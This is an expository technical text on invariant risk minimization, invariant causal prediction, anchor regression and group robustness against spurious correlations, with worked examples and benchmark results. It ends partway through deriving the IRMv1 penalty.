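# Invariant risk minimization, adversarial regularization and causally motivated training against spurious correlations, and when they act only as regularizers

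## Spurious correlations and what the remedies are meant to do

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but can change or vanish elsewhere. A model that relies on one can fail on data that differ from its training set, even if it scores well on similar data. Several training methods aim to prevent this. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) takes data from several sources and penalizes the model when the best use of its features differs from source to source. Adversarial regularization trains a second network to predict an unwanted attribute from the model's internal representation, and trains the model to make that prediction impossible. Other methods derive a penalty from a diagram of what causes what in the data. All of these penalties also make it harder to fit the training data closely, which sometimes improves accuracy on new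 data by itself. A method that beats ordinary training may therefore not have done so by reducing the model's reliance on spurious correlations.

### The cow on the beach

The usual illustration is a classifier for cows and camels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

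That thought experiment has a real observation behind it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave cow pictures to a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture correctly with 99% confidence, but for one cow on a beach its top five labels included water and seashore and no animal. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on images from some locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from locations it was not trained on. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these figures to 8% and 20%, but the relative gap grew. Background scenery therefore probably does not explain the whole gap, since a crop still carries the lighting and viewing angle of its camera.

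In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that the two quantities move together by chance or because something else drives both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few machine-learning papers rely on a causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it will not generalize, because a human would not use it, or because it does harm. A correlation can be spurious by one definition and not by another. The tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious. But a model that predicted tides from moonlight would go on working, so the correlation is not spurious under the definition in terms of changing conditions. Related terms include "shortcut",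 which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves for cases where a model actually bases its decision on the spurious correlation, and "Clever Hans behaviour", named after a horse that seemed to understand speech but was watching its questioners' faces.

### Environments, risk and ordinary training

An environment is a set of data gathered under one condition, such as a place, a source or a period. The theory treats it as one probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

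R_e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) follows the distribution of e

and ℓ is a loss function, a number that grows with the size of the error. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training data and minimizes the average loss. It rests on the assumption that future data will follow the same distribution as the pool.

Under that assumption there is nothing wrong with using the grass. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between how much of a spurious correlation a regression model absorbs and its test loss, so that on data like the training data the correlation can help. The trouble appears only when the standard of success changes to out-of-distribution (OOD) risk:

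R_OOD(f) = max of R_e(f) over all environments e in E_all

The set E_all contains every condition of interest, including those that nobody has observed, so no one can compute this maximum from training data. Every remedy therefore needs an assumption about how the unseen environments relate to the seen ones, and extra information to make use of that assumption. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the common practice of shuffling data from different environments together discards such information. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pastures and 90% in another's. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable, and shuffling hides it.

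### Structural equations, causal graphs and interventions

The assumptions usually come in the language of causation. A structural equation states how a variable gets its value from its direct causes plus some noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use a system of three:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect, here X₁ → Y → X₂. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, leaves the rest unchanged, and produces a new environment. It is valid only if it preserves the expected value of Y given Y's direct causes and keeps the noise in Y within bounds.

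The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. When σ² is 10, the least-squares predictor puts a weight of 10/11 on X₂ and 1/11 on X₁; when σ² is 20, the weights are 20/21 and 1/21. ERM relies almost entirely on X₂, the effect of Y, because X₂ predicts Y with less noise than X₁ does. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000, while the rule "predict Y = X₁" has the same error as before. It is the only rule whose OOD risk stays finite. However, giving up a spurious feature lowers training accuracy even when the method works as intended. With σ² at 10, the rule's mean squared error in training is 10, against about 0.9 for the least-squares predictor.

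In this example, X₁ causes the label and the label causes X₂. Prediction tasks divide in the same way. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, call prediction causal when the input causes the label, and anti-causal when the label causes the input. Handwritten digit recognition is their anti-causal example, since a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In a causal task, a change in the distribution of inputs gives no reason to expect a change in how the label depends on them. In an anti-causal task, the stable mechanism runs from label to input, so the relationship the model needs, how the label depends on the input, changes whenever the mix of labels changes.

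In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) give two examples from text. Predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will get is causal because readers vote after reading it, while predicting a film critic's star rating from the review is anti-causal because the critic's opinion shaped the words. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) sorts common language tasks by whether the label is an annotation added to a finished text, and finds that the datasets for some tasks, such as machine translation, mix both directions.

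Whether a prediction task is causal or anti-causal is open to dispute. In a dialogue that closes the IRM paper, one character argues that most image classification is causal, since the labels record how human annotators responded to the pixels. Predicting a later biopsy result from an X-ray would still be anti-causal. The dispute matters in practice because Veitch and colleagues show that the right penalty depends on the causal direction.

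### Three ways a spurious correlation arises

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, separate three mechanisms and build each of them into text data.

**The label generates the feature**, as it does X₂ above. Grunenwald and colleagues insert a marker word throughout each text. The marker agrees with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test data.

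**A common cause drives both the feature and the label.** Suppose books attract more cheerful reviews than clothes, and book buyers also click "helpful" more readily. Cheerful wording then predicts helpfulness without contributing to it. In the constructed version, a hidden coin toss influences the label and determines a marker word. The marker does not match the toss in 1% of examples in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 100% in the test data.

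Selecting which examples to include in a dataset can create a spurious correlation. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will correlate with high ratings in the dataset even if it doesn't among all films. Grunenwald and colleagues imitate this selection by discarding examples until a chosen feature agrees with the label in 70% or 90% of those that remain.

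ERM relied on all three markers. Its accuracy dropped in all nine combinations of marker and text dataset, from 81% to 12% in the worst case and from 74% to 62% in the mildest. A score of 12% on a two-way choice is far below chance, so the model was following the marker. The test is harsh because it reverses every correlation completely, and the markers are artificial.

More data of the same kind helps against only some spurious correlations. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that sampling introduces, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds, from those already present in the world. Waterbirds, for example, do spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative sample would contain that correlation.

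### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Much of the experimental work uses two image datasets in the form that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave them. For Waterbirds they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities; the task is to recognize blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Label and attribute together divide each dataset into four groups, for which *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts:

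| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

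Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group, and 94.8% and 41.1% respectively on CelebA. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain how this measure relates directly to OOD risk. If every environment mixes the same groups in different proportions, the risk in an environment is a weighted average of the group risks, so it never exceeds the risk on the worst group. The worst possible environment therefore consists of that group alone. This argument does not cover new camera locations or new hospitals, where the test data contain things that no training group contained.

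The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. Results also depend on how strong the correlation is and how carefully the baseline was trained. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) varied the share of Waterbirds images with the typical background, and ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 84% when the share was 70% to 30% when it was 100%. At the standard share of 95%, it was 71%, eleven percentage points above the figure from Sagawa and colleagues for nominally the same method on the same data.

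### Weight decay and early stopping

Regularization is anything that limits how closely a model fits its training data. Weight decay, or an L2 penalty, adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the model's parameters and λ is the penalty weight. This discourages large parameters and leads to a smoother fit. Early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data, before the model has learned every example. Neither method uses any information about which features are spurious.

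Sagawa and colleagues tried the two on ERM and on group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss and needs a group label for every training image. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
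|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, long training | 60.0 (97.3) | 76.9 (97.4) | 41.1 (94.8) | 41.1 (94.7) |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3 (95.7) | 84.6 (96.6) | 37.8 (95.8) | 86.7 (93.5) |
| Early stopping | 6.7 (93.8) | 86.0 (93.2) | 25.0 (94.6) | 88.3 (91.8) |

With default settings, both methods fit practically every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Qiao and Low describe how a large model can do this without learning much about birds. It uses the background to classify the majority and memorizes the exceptions, which does not help it classify new exceptions. Strong weight decay prevents this memorization. Because ERM minimizes only the average loss, its accuracy on the small group then falls to 36%, even in training. Regularization alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, group labels alone made no difference, but combining them with regularization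 more than doubled worst-group accuracy. Regularization does not always harm ERM, though. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, early stopping left ERM's worst-group accuracy at 66%.

In theory, a plain penalty can't be expected to pick out the right features. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analyse a linear model whose inputs mix shortcuts with causal features that aren't identified as causal. An L2 penalty shrinks the weights on both. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of weights and tends to set weights to zero, can keep the shortcut and drop the causal feature when the two are strongly correlated. Arjovsky and colleagues add that spurious features, such as a large patch of green, are often simpler than causal ones, so pressure towards simple solutions favours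 them.

### Targeted remedy or generic regularizer

Each remedy uses an extra signal. IRM uses environment labels, adversarial regularization uses a marked attribute, and other remedies use a causal diagram or human hints about where to look. A targeted remedy improves OOD accuracy because this signal steers the model away from the spurious feature, whereas a generic regularizer, when it helps, does so by limiting how closely the model fits the training data. The same method may work in both ways, and we cannot tell from a higher test score alone how much each contributed.

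Training accuracy is one clue to whether a remedy is targeted, because a targeted remedy should lower it by what the spurious feature contributed and little more. That contribution is easy to calculate on Colored MNIST, a synthetic test from the IRM paper. The label indicates whether a handwritten digit is below five, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape can support at most 75% accuracy. The image's colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on average in training and 10% in the test. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. Colour accounts for ten of the 12.4 points above 75% in training, and the other 2.4 can only come from memorizing wrong labels. A model trained without colour scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. A remedy that ends with training accuracy far below 73.5% has damaged something besides the use of colour. The calculation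 is harder on real data, because nobody knows how much of the original accuracy came from memorization.

The more decisive test is a placebo control, which replaces the special signal with a random or irrelevant one and changes nothing else. For example, if the Waterbirds images were assigned to groups at random, every group would resemble the whole dataset, the worst group's loss would be close to the average, and group DRO would behave much like ERM. Its worst-group accuracy under strong weight decay should then fall from 84.6% towards ERM's 21.3%. Sagawa and colleagues ran a milder version on CelebA, replacing gender with the related attribute of wearing lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM. The poorer signal gave a smaller gain, as expected of a targeted remedy. A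 generic regularizer should work equally well with a random signal. This happened with a family of visual question answering methods, where random cues did as well as human ones.

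## Using stability across environments to find causal features

Environment labels record where each example came from but not which features are spurious, so a method that has only these labels must work out from the data which features to rely on. One way is to look for features whose relationship to the target label stays the same in every environment. The causal justification is that changing other parts of a system does not alter how a variable responds to its direct causes.

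### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, built a statistical procedure on this property, known as invariant causal prediction (ICP). It suits tables in which each column is a meaningful variable, such as the activity of a gene. Its central assumption is that some set of variables S* satisfies the same equation in every environment:

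Y = μ + Xβ + ε

The coefficients β are non-zero only for the variables in S*. The noise ε is independent of those variables and has the same distribution in every environment, while the distribution of X may change in any way. In a linear structural model, the direct causes of Y meet these conditions if no environment includes an intervention on Y and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The analyst does not need to know which variables the interventions changed, or how.

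The procedure has three steps:

1. Take every subset S of the variables, including the empty one, and test whether its relationship to Y is the same in all environments. A fast version of the test fits one regression of Y on S to the pooled data. It then compares the residuals (actual minus predicted values) in each environment with those in the rest, and rejects S if their means or variances differ significantly.
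2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Output the variables that appear in all of the kept subsets.

Suppose each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α. The output Ŝ then satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

so with α at 0.05 there is at least a 95% chance that the output contains no variable from outside S*. The proof is short. If the test keeps S*, then S* is one of the sets in the intersection, and the intersection cannot contain anything else. Only a wrong rejection of S* can cause an error, however many other subsets the procedure tests.

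The guarantee does not cover missed causes, and an empty output satisfies it trivially. ICP is conservative in this sense: it leaves out any variable that some stable subset can do without. The chain X₁ → Y → X₂ from the previous section shows how much depends on what the environments happen to change. In the first environment, let X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10, and the noise in X₂ variance 1. With unlimited data, ICP would give these results:

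| Change in the second environment | Subsets that pass | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of X₁ rises to 20 | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | {X₁} |
| Variance of the noise in X₂ rises to 2 | empty set, {X₁} | empty set |
| Variances of X₁ and of the noise in Y both rise to 20 | none | none |

In the first case, X₂ passes together with X₁, although X₂ is an effect of Y, because nothing disturbed the link between X₂ and Y. Taking the intersection removes X₂. In the second case, the distribution of Y does not change, so even the empty set passes and ICP returns nothing. Peters and colleagues point out that intervening on an effect of Y can only rule that variable out as a cause. They prove that ICP can identify all the causes if there is a separate intervention on every variable other than Y, or if one environment disturbs the noise in all of those variables at once. With data from a single environment,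 ICP always returns nothing, apart from testing errors.

### The regression on X₁ and X₂

The last row of the table is the example from the IRM paper. ICP rejects even {X₁} because the variance of the residuals doubles, although the coefficient on X₁ stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the best predictor be the same in every environment, and let the size of its errors vary.

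Write v for the variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y. Least squares then gives:

- regression on X₁ alone: a coefficient of 1
- regression on X₂ alone: a coefficient of v/(v + ½)
- regression on both: 1/(v + 1) on X₁ and v/(v + 1) on X₂

The third line follows from treating X₁ and X₂ as two estimates of Y with error variances v and 1. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, and scaling the weights 1/v and 1 to add up to one gives the coefficients above. When v is 10 and 20, the weight on X₂ is 10/11 and 20/21, as in the previous section. Only the regression on X₁ has a coefficient that does not depend on v. Predicting the average of Y without any features is also stable but useless, so a method has to select for both stability and accuracy.

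ERM on an equal mixture of the two environments puts 15/16 of the weight on X₂. Setting X₂ to one million gives this predictor an enormous error, as before, but under smaller interventions it can still beat the causal rule, "predict Y = X₁". Suppose an intervention adds a constant s to X₂ in the environment where v is 10. The mean squared error of the ERM predictor becomes about 0.92 + 0.88s², while that of the causal rule stays at 10. ERM remains more accurate until s exceeds 3.2, which is 0.7 of a standard deviation of X₂. The causal rule is still the safest choice when the intervention could be arbitrary.

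### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise with an adjustable setting. An anchor A is a variable from outside the system that makes the data vary, such as the environment label. Let r = Y − Xb be the residual of a predictor with coefficients b, and let P_A r be the best linear prediction of r from A. When A is the environment label, P_A r is simply the average residual in each environment. Anchor regression chooses b to minimize

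E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²]

The first term measures how much the residuals vary within environments, and the second measures how much their averages differ between environments. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. Increasing γ pushes the predictor's average errors in different environments closer together. As γ goes to infinity, the method becomes instrumental-variables regression, a standard technique in economics for estimating causal effects. It recovers the causal coefficients if, among other conditions, the anchor affects Y only through X.

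If v stays at 10 in the same chain and the two environments shift X₂ by +1 and −1, the weight on X₂ is 10/(11 + γ) and the weight on X₁ is 1 minus that.

| γ | Weight on X₂ | Squared error, shifts of 1 as in training | Squared error, shifts of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.83 | 1.7 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| no limit (causal rule) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

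For shifts of 10, γ = 100 works best, slightly better than the causal rule. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove more generally that each γ minimizes the worst expected error over all shifts up to a certain strength, in the directions the anchor moved the training data. This holds even if the anchor affects Y directly or acts through hidden variables, although the coefficients then lose their causal meaning. The user still has to guess how large future shifts will be.

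The anchor regression penalty depends only on differences in averages between environments. In the IRM paper's example, the environments differ in variance but every average is zero, so anchor regression gives the same answer as least squares for any positive γ.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also relate their penalty to generic regularization. A ridge penalty, the regression form of weight decay, also solves a worst-case problem, in which the inputs at test time carry additional random measurement error. It protects against noise in each feature regardless of what changed between environments, whereas the anchor penalty protects against the kinds of shift seen across environments. A placebo control with random environment labels would separate the two. The average residual in a large sample would then be close to zero in every environment, so anchor regression would reduce to least squares.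 The ridge penalty would have the same effect as before because it does not use the labels.

### Causal features on real tabular data

The theory suggests that a model restricted to causal features should generalize better to a new domain. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks about people, such as predicting income, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. In each task they kept one domain out of training, such as New England for income and the American South for voting.

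Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, drawing on published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set added features whose effect on the label is plausible but uncertain, and features that both affect the label and are affected by it. Of the 25 features in the diabetes task, they classed four as causal, including education and former smoking. Another 13 were arguably causal, such as diet, which affects the risk of diabetes but which people also change after a diagnosis. They classed high blood pressure as anti-causal because diabetes raises the risk of it. They trained models ranging from boosted decision trees to neural networks on each set of features, about 42,000 models in all, and tuned them only on data from the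 training domains.

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, up to error bars. The arguably causal features also gave better accuracy than the strictly causal ones in all 16. On moving to the new domain, models with only causal features lost significantly more accuracy than models with all features in seven tasks. They lost less in only one, hospital mortality, where the causal-only models simply predicted the more common outcome. Adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had any, contrary to what the X₁, Y, X₂ example would suggest.

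Nastl and Hardt also tried five methods that search for invariance, including IRM, on the eight tasks with enough training domains. None improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. ICP was practical on six tasks and identified causes in one of them.

Part of the deficit probably comes from having so few features. The causal set for hospital mortality has five of 7,491 features, and the set for income has four of 23. Mistakes in sorting the features are a less likely explanation. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and drew 500 random subsets of features for most tasks. Almost nothing beat the full set of features. The exception was predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the random subsets that did better on this task lacked the feature for the skill being tested, which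 is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tasks did not meet the conditions of the theory. In the three datasets with the largest gaps between causal and full models, many of the features classified as causal were the ones whose relationship to the label changed most between domains, such as place of birth and race in the income task. Many of the other features hardly changed. If the true causal mechanism is stable, either the features were misclassified or unmeasured variables were interfering. They also ran a simulation in which the effect of the non-causal features either stayed the same or reversed its sign in the test data. The full model performed better when the effect stayed the same, and the causal model performed better when it reversed.

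This reply explains the result but does not show that the practical advice works. Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory and that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. Machlanski and colleagues object that the study did not check whether features were stable before calling them causal. But ICP does check stability, and it returned causes in only one of six tasks. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports somewhat more success with a rule-learning method that looks for invariance.

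*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* reports results on six of the same datasets. Using stability helped the method pick out more causal features than its ordinary counterpart on four of them, but accuracy was similar.

Causal features predict better when someone intervenes directly on a predictor. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes models trained on an observational study to predict lung cancer. A model with all features was slightly better on another observational study, but the causally restricted model was better on a randomized trial. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) describes experiments that alter the activity of single genes. When the altered gene was a non-causal predictor, a model built on an invariant subset of predictors made less severe errors than one trained on the pooled data. Differences between American regions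 or insurance types are not interventions of this kind. If domains differ only in how often each combination of feature values occurs, the best predictor from all features is the same in every domain, and dropping features can only lose information.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariant methods often do worse than ERM on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not determine which features are invariant, and an invariant set may still predict weakly in the domain of interest. They analyse linear regression with plentiful training data, a few labelled examples from the new domain, and a list of candidate feature sets, such as the causes of skin cancer alone, or the causes plus a symptom that may or may not have shifted. If the best of M candidates has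 a lower risk in the new domain than any other by at least a margin Δ, and the inputs in the two domains are not too different, then on the order of log(M)/Δ labelled examples are enough to benefit from the best candidate. With far fewer, no algorithm can do so reliably. Large shifts produce large margins, so causal knowledge, even if incomplete, is most useful when the new domain is very different.

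### Computational limits

ICP also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, because it tests up to 2^p subsets of p variables, which is about a million for 20 variables and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Peters and colleagues suggest some shortcuts. The search can stop as soon as the kept subsets have no variable in common, since the output will then be empty. An analyst can also assume that there are at most s causes, which reduces the number of tests to the order of p^s, or first discard variables that an ordinary regression does not use. Discarding variables weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, and that weaker guarantee holds only if the screening keeps all the causes with probability at least 1 − α.

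*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists. Unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false, no algorithm can always answer this question in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem remains NP-hard even when the data determine the invariant set uniquely, so the difficulty does not come from ambiguous data. This is a worst-case result and does not establish how hard the problem is on typical datasets.

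Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, reach a related conclusion for randomly generated data, but under a stronger assumption. They assume that data can be generated with labels that depend on a hidden combination of a few features, which exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples but no polynomial-time algorithm can. To these data they add one spurious feature, equal to the label times a factor that differs by environment, plus noise. Any polynomial-time algorithm that recovered the invariant combination with reasonable accuracy would contradict the assumption, even with only two environments. Hardness results for related problems motivate the assumption, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that those results imply it. The spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments.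 Finding the predictive combination is hard, and would be just as hard without the spurious feature.

Their statistical results are more useful for deciding which data to collect. In a linear model with normally distributed data, the number of examples needed per environment is inversely proportional to the square of how far the spurious features shift between environments. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the examples needed, and a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. If the spurious features do not shift at all, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are invariant.

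Images pose a further problem for subset selection because no single pixel is a cause or an effect of the label. IRM extends the search for stability to learned features, and replaces testing subsets with a penalty that gradient descent can minimize.

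## The IRM objective and its gradient penalty

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. In an image network, w might be the last layer and Φ everything before it. Arjovsky and colleagues also use the word "classifier" for regression. They call the combined model w∘Φ (Φ first, then w) an invariant predictor if the same w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment.

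For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best possible classifier predicts the expected label given the features. The definition then amounts to requiring that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment

for each feature value h that the environments share. Unlike ICP, this allows the size of the errors to vary between environments, and it applies to learned features as well as to the columns of a table.

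### The two-level problem

IRM looks for the most accurate predictor that meets this condition in the training environments:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: w minimizes R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The sum is the ordinary training loss, and minimizing it without the constraint would be ERM. If the constraint were the only requirement, the stable but useless rule of always predicting the average of Y could satisfy it in the chain X₁ → Y → X₂.

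The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own optimization. To check a single candidate Φ, we would have to find the best classifier for it in each environment. Training a neural network means adjusting Φ thousands of times, so repeating this check at every step would take a great deal of computation.

An alternative that takes less computation is to keep a single level of optimization and minimize the risk in the worst training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, minimizing some weighted average of the environments' risks would give the same solution. This does not help in the chain, because with the variance v of X₁ and of the noise in Y at 10 and 20, as before, minimizing any such average still puts a weight of more than 0.9 on X₂.

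The constraint is motivated by its connection with causes. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y, and that this predictor also has the lowest OOD risk. In practice, we can impose the constraint only on the training environments. Invariance there may not carry over to all the others, and the linear theorem below addresses this question for a restricted case.

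### From a distance between classifiers to a smooth penalty

The first step towards a practical method is to replace the constraint with a penalty:

Σ_e [ R_e(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e) ]

Here D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ is the weight on this penalty. Gradient descent needs a D that changes smoothly with Φ and w.

The obvious choice is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment. If the classifier is a least-squares regression, the best one has a formula:

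w_e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY]

with both expectations taken in environment e, and D_dist = ‖w − w_e‖².

The chain shows why this fails. Let Φ output X₁ and c·X₂, where c controls how much of the spurious feature gets through, and let w = (1, 0), which uses only the first output. The representation we want has c = 0. For any other c, the best classifier simply undoes the scaling of X₂. It puts 1/(v + 1) on the first output and v/((v + 1)c) on the second, and the second weight grows without limit as c approaches zero. The distance becomes

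D_dist = (v/(v + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²)

At c = 0, the second output carries no information, the best classifier is (1, 0), and D_dist drops to zero. For c > 0, D_dist falls as c grows, so gradient descent would move away from the right answer. Arjovsky and colleagues found that even heavy regularization of the regression did not fix this.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. A least-squares classifier is optimal exactly when it satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], and we can measure how badly w violates these equations without solving them:

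D_lin = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

This is zero if and only if w is optimal in environment e. In the chain, the first equation holds for any c and the two sides of the second differ by cv, so D_lin = c²v². The table compares the two measures for v = 10.

| c | D_dist | D_lin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

D_lin falls steadily to zero as c does, so gradient descent can reduce it. It is a polynomial in Φ and w but is generally not convex, so it can have several separate minima.

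### Fixing the classifier at 1

The flaw in D_lin is that it can shrink without any change in the model's behaviour. If Φ is multiplied by a small number γ and w is divided by γ, the predictions and the ordinary loss stay the same, but D_lin is multiplied by γ². With γ = 0.01, the penalty is 10,000 times smaller.

Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w and training only Φ. This loses little flexibility, because the classifier can undo any invertible change to the features. We can therefore rewrite a given predictor with almost any non-zero w by adjusting Φ. The task is then to find a representation for which the fixed w is optimal in every environment.

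The fixed classifier can even be the single number 1, in which case Φ outputs the prediction itself. This looks odd, since a classifier with one number has almost nothing to optimize. The justification for linear models is a theorem about the coefficients b of the whole predictor. If the environments' risks are convex and differentiable, b is an invariant predictor for some choice of Φ and w if and only if

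b · ∇R_e(b) = 0 in every environment e

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when we scale all the predictions up or down together. The condition therefore requires that, to first order, no such rescaling reduces the risk in any environment.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If w is optimal on top of Φ, rescaling w cannot lower the risk, and rescaling w rescales the predictions. For the other direction, if b meets the condition, it is perpendicular to the gradient of each environment's risk at b. A Φ that discards only these gradient directions therefore still allows b as a predictor. No classifier on top of this Φ does better than b, because none of the remaining directions lowers the risk.

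The condition is easy to solve for the chain. With weights b₁ on X₁ and b₂ on X₂, and squared error as the loss, it becomes

b₁² + 2b₁b₂ + 2b₂² + b₂²/v = b₁ + 2b₂

For one value of v, this is an ellipse that passes through the least-squares solution for that environment, so a single environment does not rule out the ERM solution. With v = 10 and v = 20, a solution must lie on both ellipses. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves b₂²/20 = 0, so b₂ must be zero. Then b₁ is either 1, which gives the causal rule, or 0, which gives a predictor that always outputs zero. The causal rule has the lower summed squared error, 30 versus 60, so minimizing the ordinary loss selects it.

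If the environment labels in this example were random, both ellipses would coincide, the least-squares solution would lie on them, and IRM with unlimited data would return the same answer as ERM. The zero predictor always satisfies the condition. The penalty is positive everywhere around each of the two candidates, so when λ is large, a training run that starts close to zero can get stuck there. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the objective is sensitive to where training starts.

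### IRMv1

The last step is to extend the penalty beyond least squares. With the classifier fixed at 1, D_lin equals, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the risk with respect to that 1. This derivative exists for any differentiable loss and any network, which gives the practical version of the method, IRMv1:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

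The number w is a "dummy" classifier that stays fixed during training and is there only so that the risk can be differentiated with respect to it. If the network has several outputs, w multiplies all of them.

In binary classification, the derivative has a simple form. Let z be the network's output for an example, called the logit, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the probability it assigns to label 1. With cross-entropy as the loss and y the true label, 0 or 1, the derivative in environment e is

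g_e = average of z(σ(z) − y)

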